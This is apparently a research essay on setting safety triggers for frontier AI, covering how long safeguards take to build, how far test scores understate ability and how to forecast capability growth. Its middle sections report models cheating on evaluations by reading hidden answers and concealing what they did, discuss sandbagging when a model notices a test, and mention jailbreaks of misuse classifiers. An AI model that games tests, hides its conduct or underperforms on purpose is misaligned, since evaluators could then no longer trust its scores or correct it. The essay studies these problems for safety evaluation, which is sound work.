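Safeguards differ so much in how long they take to put in place that a single average would be misleading. Some can be ready in weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks while it tightened monitoring and security, though many Astra-related workloads stayed on hold until they could meet a stricter standard. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. A company can switch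 on monitoring quickly if it already has the software and is willing to pay for the computing power.

Protection against misuse by outsiders has taken longer. Anthropic was already preparing the safeguards for its next danger level in September 2023, and its teams were still building those meant to prevent misuse in October 2024. They planned four layers: access controls on who could use the model and how, classifiers (smaller models trained to recognize dangerous requests and answers) to check conversations as they happened, slower and more thorough monitoring afterward, and a process for finding and fixing jailbreaks. Anthropic switched the safeguards on in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, about 20 months after first describing them.

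Those 20 months show that a company which publishes a trigger may be more than a year from having the response ready. They don't measure how fast a company could do the work, because Anthropic did not think any of its models needed the safeguards during most of that time, so it had little reason to hurry, and it revised the requirements along the way. Testing also takes time once the software exists. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected outside experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each dangerous topic trying to get around the protections.

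Each time somebody defeats a misuse classifier, the developer also faces a new, shorter deadline for repairing it. As an example of fixing a newly discovered jailbreak promptly, Anthropic's 2023 policy gave half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If misuse would take a month to cause a catastrophe, the company would have about two weeks to make the repair.

Security against hostile states takes longest. RAND, an American research institute, sets out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The third is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, the fourth to stop most ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth to stop most of the operations those states treat as a top priority. RAND concluded that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would require much more investment over the coming years. Anthropic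 likewise expected in its 2023 policy that security against states would need new research and "multiple years of advance planning". In April 2026 the company reported that it had launched "moonshot" research projects on ways to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers. A developer can't yet schedule the results of such research as it would an engineering job.

No practical margin could cover a delay like that. If the necessary security takes three years to build and the time horizon doubles every six months, the illustrative rate used earlier, the horizon will double six times before the security is ready. For an unsafe level of 160 hours, the trigger would have to be set at 2.5 hours, even if the wait, the tests and the decision took no time. That is slightly less than METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the developer would have had to start building by the time it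 had a comparable model. Work that takes years has to begin on a fixed date or in response to a much earlier trigger.

Pausing training can extend the margin, but recent pauses were short compared with these building times. OpenAI's August pause in deployment-focused training lasted two weeks. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Six weeks would be enough to improve monitoring, but not to build misuse protections from scratch.

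### How nuclear plants set their shutdown points

Nuclear engineers have to solve a similar problem. The US regulation 10 CFR 50.36 requires each plant to have safety limits on quantities such as reactor pressure, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The operator must also choose settings at which protective equipment acts automatically, so that it corrects an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.105 largely endorses an industry standard's method for choosing these settings when instruments are imperfect.

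Engineers start from the limit and subtract the amount by which the quantity could rise while the sensors and equipment respond. They also subtract known biases in full, such as the amount by which a sensor always reads low. They combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because these errors are unlikely to all be large and in the same direction at once.

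Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure limit is 1,000 units and pressure can rise by 5 units a second. The equipment takes 4 seconds to respond, the sensor reads 10 units low, and two independent random errors can reach 6 and 8 units.

Set point = 1,000 − (5 × 4) − 10 − √(6² + 8²) = 1,000 − 20 − 10 − 10 = 960

Adding the two random errors directly would take off 14 units instead of 10 and put the set point at 956. The plant would be slightly safer but would have more needless shutdowns.

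The same calculation works for an AI trigger if every term is in doublings. Growth over the lead time takes the place of the rise in pressure. If tests are known to understate ability by some amount, the developer subtracts all of it. Independent random errors of 0.6 and 0.8 doublings combine to 1.0. The AI calculation also includes an allowance for jumps, which the pressure example lacks because the engineers assumed a maximum rate at which pressure could rise.

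The method is more useful as a way to organize the terms than as a source of precise numbers. Plant engineers can check a pressure sensor against an instrument of known accuracy, and Regulatory Guide 1.105 accepts error estimates that cover 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring an AI model's true ability, so a developer can't establish how large the bias is, let alone with that confidence. The limit is also much less certain, because the unsafe level of AI capability depends on estimates of what attackers will do, whereas physics and engineering tests determine how much pressure a vessel can withstand.

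Treating errors as independent is risky too. If the testers use poor prompts or weak software tools, all the tests may underestimate the model. Errors of 0.6 and 0.8 doublings with the same cause add up to 1.4, but the square-root rule would give 1.0, which is almost a third too low. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a sufficiently capable model with goals its developers did not intend might conceal its abilities in some tests.

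The response also differs. A reactor's protective system acts automatically within seconds, and shutting the reactor down reduces the danger. Pausing training doesn't make a model less capable. Somebody could still steal the weights, and better tools can make the same model more powerful during the pause. The time needed to build safeguards therefore matters even for a developer that stops training immediately.

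### The running example's lead time

The fictional developer has an unsafe level of 160 hours and a lead time of eight months. These figures are invented, but the evidence above suggests they are plausible for a company that has already designed its safeguards.

| Part of the lead time | Months | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the next check | 2 | The developer tests every two months and plans for the worst case |
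| Run the tests | 1 | The tests include serious attempts to draw out the model's best performance |
| Decide | 1 | Managers wait for a firm conclusion, about as long as OpenAI took over Astra |
| Put safeguards in place | 4 | Engineers build and check misuse protections from an existing design |
| Total | 8 | The steps follow one another, and the models keep improving throughout |

The eight-month total doesn't include time to build security against hostile states, so the developer must either have that security already or do without it. If the developer set its unsafe level assuming this security would be in place, and it isn't finished, the level is too high and eight months is too short.

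If the time horizon doubles every six months, it goes through 1.3 doublings in eight months, so the trigger could be no higher than about 63 hours. If it doubles every three months, it goes through 2.7 doublings in that time, and the trigger has to come down to about 25 hours. Each additional month of delay lowers the trigger by 11 percent at the slower pace and 21 percent at the faster one. Both triggers assume that the tests measure the model's ability correctly.

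## How far test scores can understate a model's ability

A model that completes a difficult task in a test can do at least that much. If it fails, the tester learns only that it failed with those tools, those instructions and that many attempts. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that tests can therefore put a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one. They point out that nobody has a principled way to tell when a tester has drawn out everything a model can do.

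One example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of them. A later project called Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. The model then exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer with a trigger at 50 percent on this test would have thought from the first result that the model was far below it, even though a better scaffold was enough to bring the model above it.

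For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart's standard is that testers must be better than any likely attacker at drawing out the dangerous ability. Testers could meet this standard in principle, and a developer can help by giving them a version of the model without safety training or letting them fine-tune it for the dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if attackers obtain the weights, and a hostile state may have more skill and money than the testers. The standard doesn't work for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because the model might use abilities that no human tester found.

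Taken strictly, this argument means that no finite margin is certain to be large enough. A developer still has to choose one, and part of it will be a judgment about how much more a determined person could get out of the model. Statistical methods can estimate only the part that covers error from having too few tasks or attempts.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. It also thinks its task lengths are probably too long, because the people it timed knew less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day. A measured horizon of 16 hours may therefore correspond to less than 16 hours of work for an experienced employee. The developer should account for this when setting the unsafe level, which should be stated in the same kind of task hours as the test. Test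 error is a separate question, so the allowance for it should not be reduced for this reason.

### Too few long tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon from test results. METR has over a hundred software tasks and has timed skilled people doing most of them. It runs a model six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to the results that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 percent chance of success.

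A common form of such a curve shows why long tasks matter so much. If *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls, then:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds on 80 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 16 hours if *k* is 2 and 32 hours if *k* is 1. The eight-hour result fits both values, and only results from longer tasks can show which is right.

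METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is 3.4 times the estimate, or about 1.8 doublings above it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was under three hours, the upper end was only 1.1 doublings above the estimate. Mythos Preview was close to the limit of what the test can measure, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's true horizon may therefore exceed 55 hours.

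The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the same limit with its hacking tasks. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could not tell how quickly the model's success rate would fall on longer tasks. This makes the upper end of AISI's estimate very uncertain.

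Running the same tasks more often doesn't help much, because a model tends to be consistently good or bad at a particular task. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs on each of six tasks are therefore much less informative than single runs on 36 different tasks.

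A model that fails all six long tasks in a test might still be able to do more than a third of tasks that long. If it could do 39 percent of them, it would still fail all six about 5 percent of the time, because 0.61 to the sixth power is about 0.05. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the model can do fewer than 39 percent of such tasks. If it failed 30 different tasks, that figure would fall to about 10 percent. Both figures assume that the tasks are a fair sample of the dangerous work, which a tester can't establish by counting failures.

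### When a model cheats on the test

How a tester scores the results can matter more than the number of tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about hidden tests.

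METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest value is more than 4.5 doublings above the lowest, and METR does not consider any of the values a robust measurement. Depending on the scoring rule, the model would be far below the fictional developer's unsafe level of 160 hours, a little over one doubling below it, or well above it.

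Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when comparing models, because it denies them credit for work they didn't do. For a safety trigger, it can understate ability, since a model that takes a shortcut may also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting every shortcut as a success overstates ability, although a model that can get into hidden files has shown a skill that matters for hacking. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

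No sensible margin could cover an uncertainty of 4.5 doublings, which is more than two years of progress at one doubling every six months. A developer with such a result should fix the tasks and test again, and not count the first result as evidence that the model is below the trigger. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so a second test may well give a clearer answer.

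METR used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment may well be correct, but a developer that relies on the trend whenever a test fails will be least able to notice a model that departs from it.

### What more effort can draw out

The elicitation gap is the ability that a test fails to draw out of a model. One cause is too little computing power for each attempt. Testers usually limit the number of tokens per attempt, which are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model that reaches the limit fails the task even if it was making progress.

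AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. When it raised the limit to 50 million in *More compute, more capability*, the task length at which the best models succeed 80 percent of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, or about 2.8 doublings. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is longer than AISI's longest task. But another recent model's task length rose by a similar 2.6 doublings, from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, which is within the range of the tasks.

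A low token limit affects longer tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. One of its simulated attacks on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed limit therefore hides the part of a model's ability that a time-horizon trigger is supposed to measure.

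The gap varies widely by type of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks, summarized long histories so that models could keep working, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They ran six models on five of the benchmarks, and AISI already had results for the other two, which test hacking. The table compares the usual token limit with the study's higher limit for four of the benchmarks.

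| Benchmark | Usual limit | Higher limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions, scored in points) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

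McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and the scores of all ten were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large limits, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. The researchers kept their methods simple, and they regard the results as a lower bound on what models can do with extra computing power.

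These gains depend partly on whether the model gets feedback on its answers. A model received credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later submitted a different answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it didn't. An attacker breaking into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked, so the larger gain is relevant to hacking. A novice following laboratory advice may not discover a mistake for weeks. A single allowance for both dangers would therefore be too small for hacking or too large for laboratory work.

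Software settings can matter as much as computing power. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model, published on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software connecting it to the games), which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its private reasoning between moves and summarized long histories. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

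These are the best scores from each harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. With both set to low effort, the gap was much larger, at 17.5 percent against 98 percent. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when changing the same two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public version of the games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that the company already used both settings in its own products. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

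Puzzle games are not dangerous, and the percentages don't convert into doublings of the time horizon. ARC Prize had a good reason to use a standard harness, which lets it compare companies' models on equal terms. For a safety trigger, though, the tester should use whichever setup produces the highest score, since a capable user would do the same. An outside tester who doesn't know which settings suit a model could miss much of its ability without any sign of a problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR finding that better elicitation changed results on some tasks much more than switching to a different version of the model.

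An older line of research measures such gains in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the new technique. Most of the techniques they reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

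At the illustrative rate used earlier, 1.5 doublings of effective compute per doubling of the time horizon, those gains equal about 1.5 and 2.9 doublings of the time horizon. But they are a poor guide to today's gap. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers, which may have featured the tasks where a technique worked best. Many techniques helped only with narrow tasks, and the gains from combining several probably don't multiply. Testers now use many of these techniques routinely, including step-by-step reasoning and web browsing, so a good test already captures their gains. The remaining gap comes from techniques that testers neglect or that nobody has invented yet.

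MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives a newer estimate, that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much computing power per answer to perform equally well. By that estimate, AISI's twentyfold increase in tokens is equivalent to about 8.5 times the training compute. At the same illustrative rate, that is roughly two doublings of the time horizon, compared with the 2.8 doublings AISI measured. MIRI also finds that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens, so a developer could in principle remove most of this error by raising the token limit until the score levels off.

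### Models that notice the test

A model may also score badly because it recognizes that it is in a test and deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"). METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but did not report how often it occurred. Recognizing a test is different from failing it on purpose, and in this case the model was cheating to get higher scores.

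The possibility that a model isn't trying still weakens a low score as evidence, and repeating the test doesn't remove the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model without it always fails, while a model that has it and tries fails 10 percent of the time by accident. If the model is sure to try, one failure lowers the chance that it has the ability from 50 to 9 percent, and ten independent failures lower it almost to zero.

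Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that a capable model would deliberately fail every test. After one failure, the chance that the model has the ability is 16 percent. After ten failures it is still 9 percent, because repeated testing rules out accidental failure but not deliberate failure. More tests of the same kind would not lower it further. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as how the model behaves in ordinary use, when it has no reason to think it is being tested.

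Fine-tuning a model on successful examples can make it reveal abilities it was holding back. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to work when people can supply the examples, as they can for known software flaws. It would not work for abilities beyond those of any human, since nobody could write the examples.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was easy to see. OpenAI had detected and reported incidents in which the model tried to conceal what it had done, which suggests that the company would also catch something more serious. But METR warned that a future model with much less visible misbehavior could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This makes the rate at which testers catch a model behaving differently an unreliable basis for an allowance, so a developer should treat signs of sandbagging as a reason to reject a low score instead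 of adding a fraction of a doubling for them.

### Turning the errors into an allowance

An allowance for test error has two parts:

Allowance = log₂(upper bound ÷ estimate) + elicitation gap in doublings

Only the upper bound matters here because overshoot happens only when a model is more capable than its score. METR's 95 percent intervals leave 2.5 percent at each end, so the true value should be below the upper end 97.5 percent of the time if the tasks and scoring are sound. A developer satisfied with 95 percent could use about 1.5 doublings instead of 1.8, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

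The running example uses Mythos Preview's 1.8 doublings for sampling error. Under METR's usual scoring rule, the upper end of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is also 1.8 doublings above its estimate, which supports this figure. The example assumes an elicitation gap of one doubling, for a total allowance of 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven. The square-root rule from nuclear engineering would give about 2.1 doublings, but weak elicitation biases scores downward, so the developer has to subtract the elicitation gap in full.

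Assuming one doubling is reasonable only if a developer tests with large token limits, its best software and fine-tuning. AISI's results suggest that a developer using a limit of 2.5 million tokens should allow 2.8 doublings for that limit alone. The table shows how much the allowance matters, using the example's unsafe level of 160 hours and eight-month lead time.

| Sampling error | Elicitation gap | Total allowance | Trigger if the horizon doubles every six months | Trigger if it doubles every three months |
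|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 doublings | 1 doubling | 2.1 doublings | 15 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 hours | 1 hour |

Without any allowance for test error, the triggers were 63 and 25 hours. Adding enough long tasks to reduce the sampling error from 1.8 to 1.1 doublings, as in METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would be worth about four months of progress at the slower pace, and raising the token limit could be worth more than ten months.

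A developer can replace the assumed doubling with its own measurements. It can test the same model at several token limits and check whether the score has stopped rising. It can also retest a year-old model with current tools and record how much the time horizon has grown. Because the weights haven't changed, any growth comes from the tools. If retests regularly show two doublings, an allowance of one is too small. Davidson and colleagues suggest tracking how fast such techniques improve to help design safety buffers.

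The retest also shows that the allowance has to last longer if a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer that keeps control of the model can test it again and strengthen its safeguards when better tools appear. Once it has published the weights, it can no longer add safeguards, so the allowance has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

Developers should also apply the allowance only once. They can either lower the trigger by 2.8 doublings and compare it with the model's raw score, or add 2.8 doublings to the score and compare it with the original trigger. If a test counts one success in ten tries as a pass, its scoring rule already includes part of the allowance.

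With the example's allowance and a doubling every six months, the trigger is 9 hours. METR's estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol are above that, so the fictional developer would already have to start its response if it had either model.

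## Forecasting steady progress between checks

The fictional developer needs eight months from passing the trigger to having working safeguards, so it has to forecast how often the time horizon will double in that period. Developers covered by the EU's Code of Practice have to estimate such timelines anyway. The usual starting point is to assume that progress continues at its recent pace.

Steady progress here means multiplying by the same factor in each period. If the time horizon goes from one hour to two in four months, steady progress would take it from 16 hours to 32 in another four months. On a logarithmic scale each doubling is a step of the same size, so steady growth is a straight line:

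log₂(horizon) = *a* + *b* × *t*

If *t* is in months, *b* is the number of doublings per month and 1 / *b* is the doubling time.

For example, METR estimated a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. At that pace, the time horizon would double 2.1 times in eight months. A real forecast should fit a trend line to every model that set a new record, rather than just two, because any single model may be unusual or badly measured.

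METR found that steady doubling fit the models released up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. METR also considered a curve that levels off, but it had seen no slowdown, and small differences in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Steady doubling is therefore a reasonable default for the next eight months, though the fit can't show how long the doubling will last.

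A developer should fit the line to its own models, including those it hasn't released. Public lists are always behind because METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and doesn't test some models. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, it estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Anthropic's published figure was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

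### Which years to fit

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The pace from 2023 onward was within 11 percent of the pace for the full period, so the choice of years seemed to matter little.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time for the whole series stayed at 196 days, but it was shorter when measured from later starting years. In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update puts the doubling time at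 roughly 3.6 months and GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 1.2 |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9 |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 2.7 |
| AISI's fit to METR's 80 percent horizons, since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview | 1.9 or 2 |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.2 |

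For the developer's unsafe level of 160 hours, the trigger would be about 70 hours if we expect 1.2 doublings between checks and about 25 hours if we expect 2.7, before any allowance for test error.

Starting the trend in a recent year captures the current pace but leaves fewer models to fit, and METR gives no uncertainty interval for its estimate since 2024. Estimates based on few models are also sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's new tasks alone reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower than before and newer ones higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

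Part of the recent speed may come from measuring progress in time horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, so any trend that starts there includes the easy stretch. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two Claude models above were already past that stretch and still imply a doubling every 3.7 months.

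Errors in the human completion times affect a forecast of growth less than they affect the horizons themselves. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth between models stays the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this on METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and reported that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent.

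Errors that affect only the newest models are more serious. METR (2026) suspects that uncertain task lengths inflate the horizons of the most capable models, and that correcting for this might lower them by 30 percent, though it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent. Lowering only the newest model's horizon by 30 percent would remove half a doubling from the measured growth.

A trend in software may also be a poor guide to other dangers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that progress in capabilities had sped up on three measures. All three lean toward programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and so train models intensively. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels, but a developer worried about biological advice should still measure the trend in that area separately.

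### A range for the next model

The line gives a central forecast, so about half of new models will land above it. A developer that wants to be safe more than half the time needs a range, and could easily pick the wrong one.

A confidence interval for the trend describes uncertainty about the trend line itself. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives between 1.5 and 2.3 doublings over eight months, with a central value of 1.86. A prediction interval, which describes where the next model is likely to fall, is wider because models don't sit exactly on the line.

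Suppose, with an invented figure, that models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of half a doubling. About 95 percent of them will then be within 0.98 doublings of it. The upper end of METR's interval is 0.41 doublings above the central value. The two sources of error are independent, so the square-root rule from nuclear engineering applies:

Upper end for a new model = 1.86 + √(0.41² + 0.98²) = 1.86 + 1.06 = 2.9 doublings

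The lower end, calculated the same way, is 0.8. A developer that used the trend's upper end of 2.3 as its growth term would expect a new model to exceed that figure about one time in 40, but with this much scatter the chance is more than one in five.

More data would narrow the confidence interval but not the scatter. Even if METR could measure the trend perfectly, the upper end for a new model would still be 2.8 doublings. METR's interval comes from resampling tasks and test runs, so it also doesn't account for a possible change in pace.

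Some of the scatter is measurement error, which the running example already covers with 1.8 doublings for sampling error. Counting that error again in the growth term would make the margin too large. If the total scatter has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and measurement error has one of 0.3, the real differences between models have a standard deviation of √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4, and only those differences belong in the forecast.

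The developer also has to choose where the forecast starts. If the newest model is well above the trend line, its result could be luck or a lasting gain. For a safety margin, it makes sense to assume the gain will last and to forecast the next eight months of growth from that model rather than from the trend line.

### How the UK's cyber forecast aged

AISI's successive published estimates can be used to test this kind of forecast on a dangerous ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

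A developer with an eight-month lead time would have needed a growth term of one doubling according to the November estimate and 1.7 doublings according to the February one. If it had set the term at one doubling in November and progress had followed the February estimate, it would have used up the term in 4.7 months, with more than three months of safeguard work left. The two later models would have left it even less time.

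AISI had checked how much its February estimate depended on individual models. Leaving out any one of them gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so an eight-month growth term would have been between 1.6 and 2 doublings. The check was useful, but it showed only that the models already tested were consistent with each other, and the next models did not fit the pattern.

AISI warned that its curve was not a prediction, but developers have to use such curves as predictions because they have nothing much better. This one was out of date within three months. Developers should therefore recalculate an eight-month forecast after every round of tests and lower the trigger if the pace has risen, even if their current model has already passed the new trigger.

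### Forecasting a large model from small ones

A developer can also forecast the results of a particular training run. It trains several small models by the same method, tests them, plots their scores against training compute, and extends the curve to the compute planned for the full run. OpenAI used this approach to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

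The forecast is useful for setting a safety margin because it is available before the large run starts. It also allows for uneven growth, which a yearly average hides. If a planned run will increase effective compute eightfold, or three doublings, then at the illustrative rate used earlier (1.5 doublings of effective compute per doubling of the time horizon), that run alone would double the time horizon twice, however few months it takes.

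The method fails when small models can't do the dangerous task at all, because scores of zero at every size give no trend to extend. The first model to score above zero may be the one the developer is worried about. Testers can partly avoid this problem by scoring the steps of a task separately, or by measuring how close a model's answer is to a correct one. Small models are also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning and better tools will improve a model after its main training. Anthropic found in a 2024 review that its techniques did not allow confident predictions of this kind, which is a reason not to base a safety margin on this method alone.

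### Forecasting from a general index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical method for combining benchmarks into a capability index. The method makes it possible to compare a model tested only on hard benchmarks with one tested only on easy ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach and provides a second way to estimate the growth term. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the best score on OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

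| Growth of the index | Doublings of the horizon per year | Doubling time | Doublings in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 2.8 | 4.3 months | 1.9 |
| 16.4 points a year | 3.3 | 3.7 months | 2.2 |

These results agree well with METR's recent doubling times, but they are not fully independent evidence, because the conversion rate comes from METR's measurements.

Naam objects that both methods measure neat benchmark tasks instead of real work. He estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on internal research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Time horizons predicted from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

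That gap is about five doublings, but it would not affect the growth term if it stayed constant. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the S-shaped curve from the previous section to each month's two rates gives a 50 percent time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months, which would make the eight-month growth term 1.6.

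The same curves put the 80 percent horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so Naam is probably right that very reliable work improved slowly. But that part of the curve lies far outside the range of tasks in the figures. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the growth. For a trigger based on the 50 percent horizon, this evidence supports a pace somewhat slower than METR's recent estimates but faster than its original doubling time of seven months.

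### Asking experts

Experts can account for things a fitted line leaves out, such as a planned data center or a new training method. But their record on AI is poor, mostly because they expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the length of the 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026, and models had nearly reached that length by May. The institute's biosecurity forecasters also expected AI to succeed on the virology test years later than it did.

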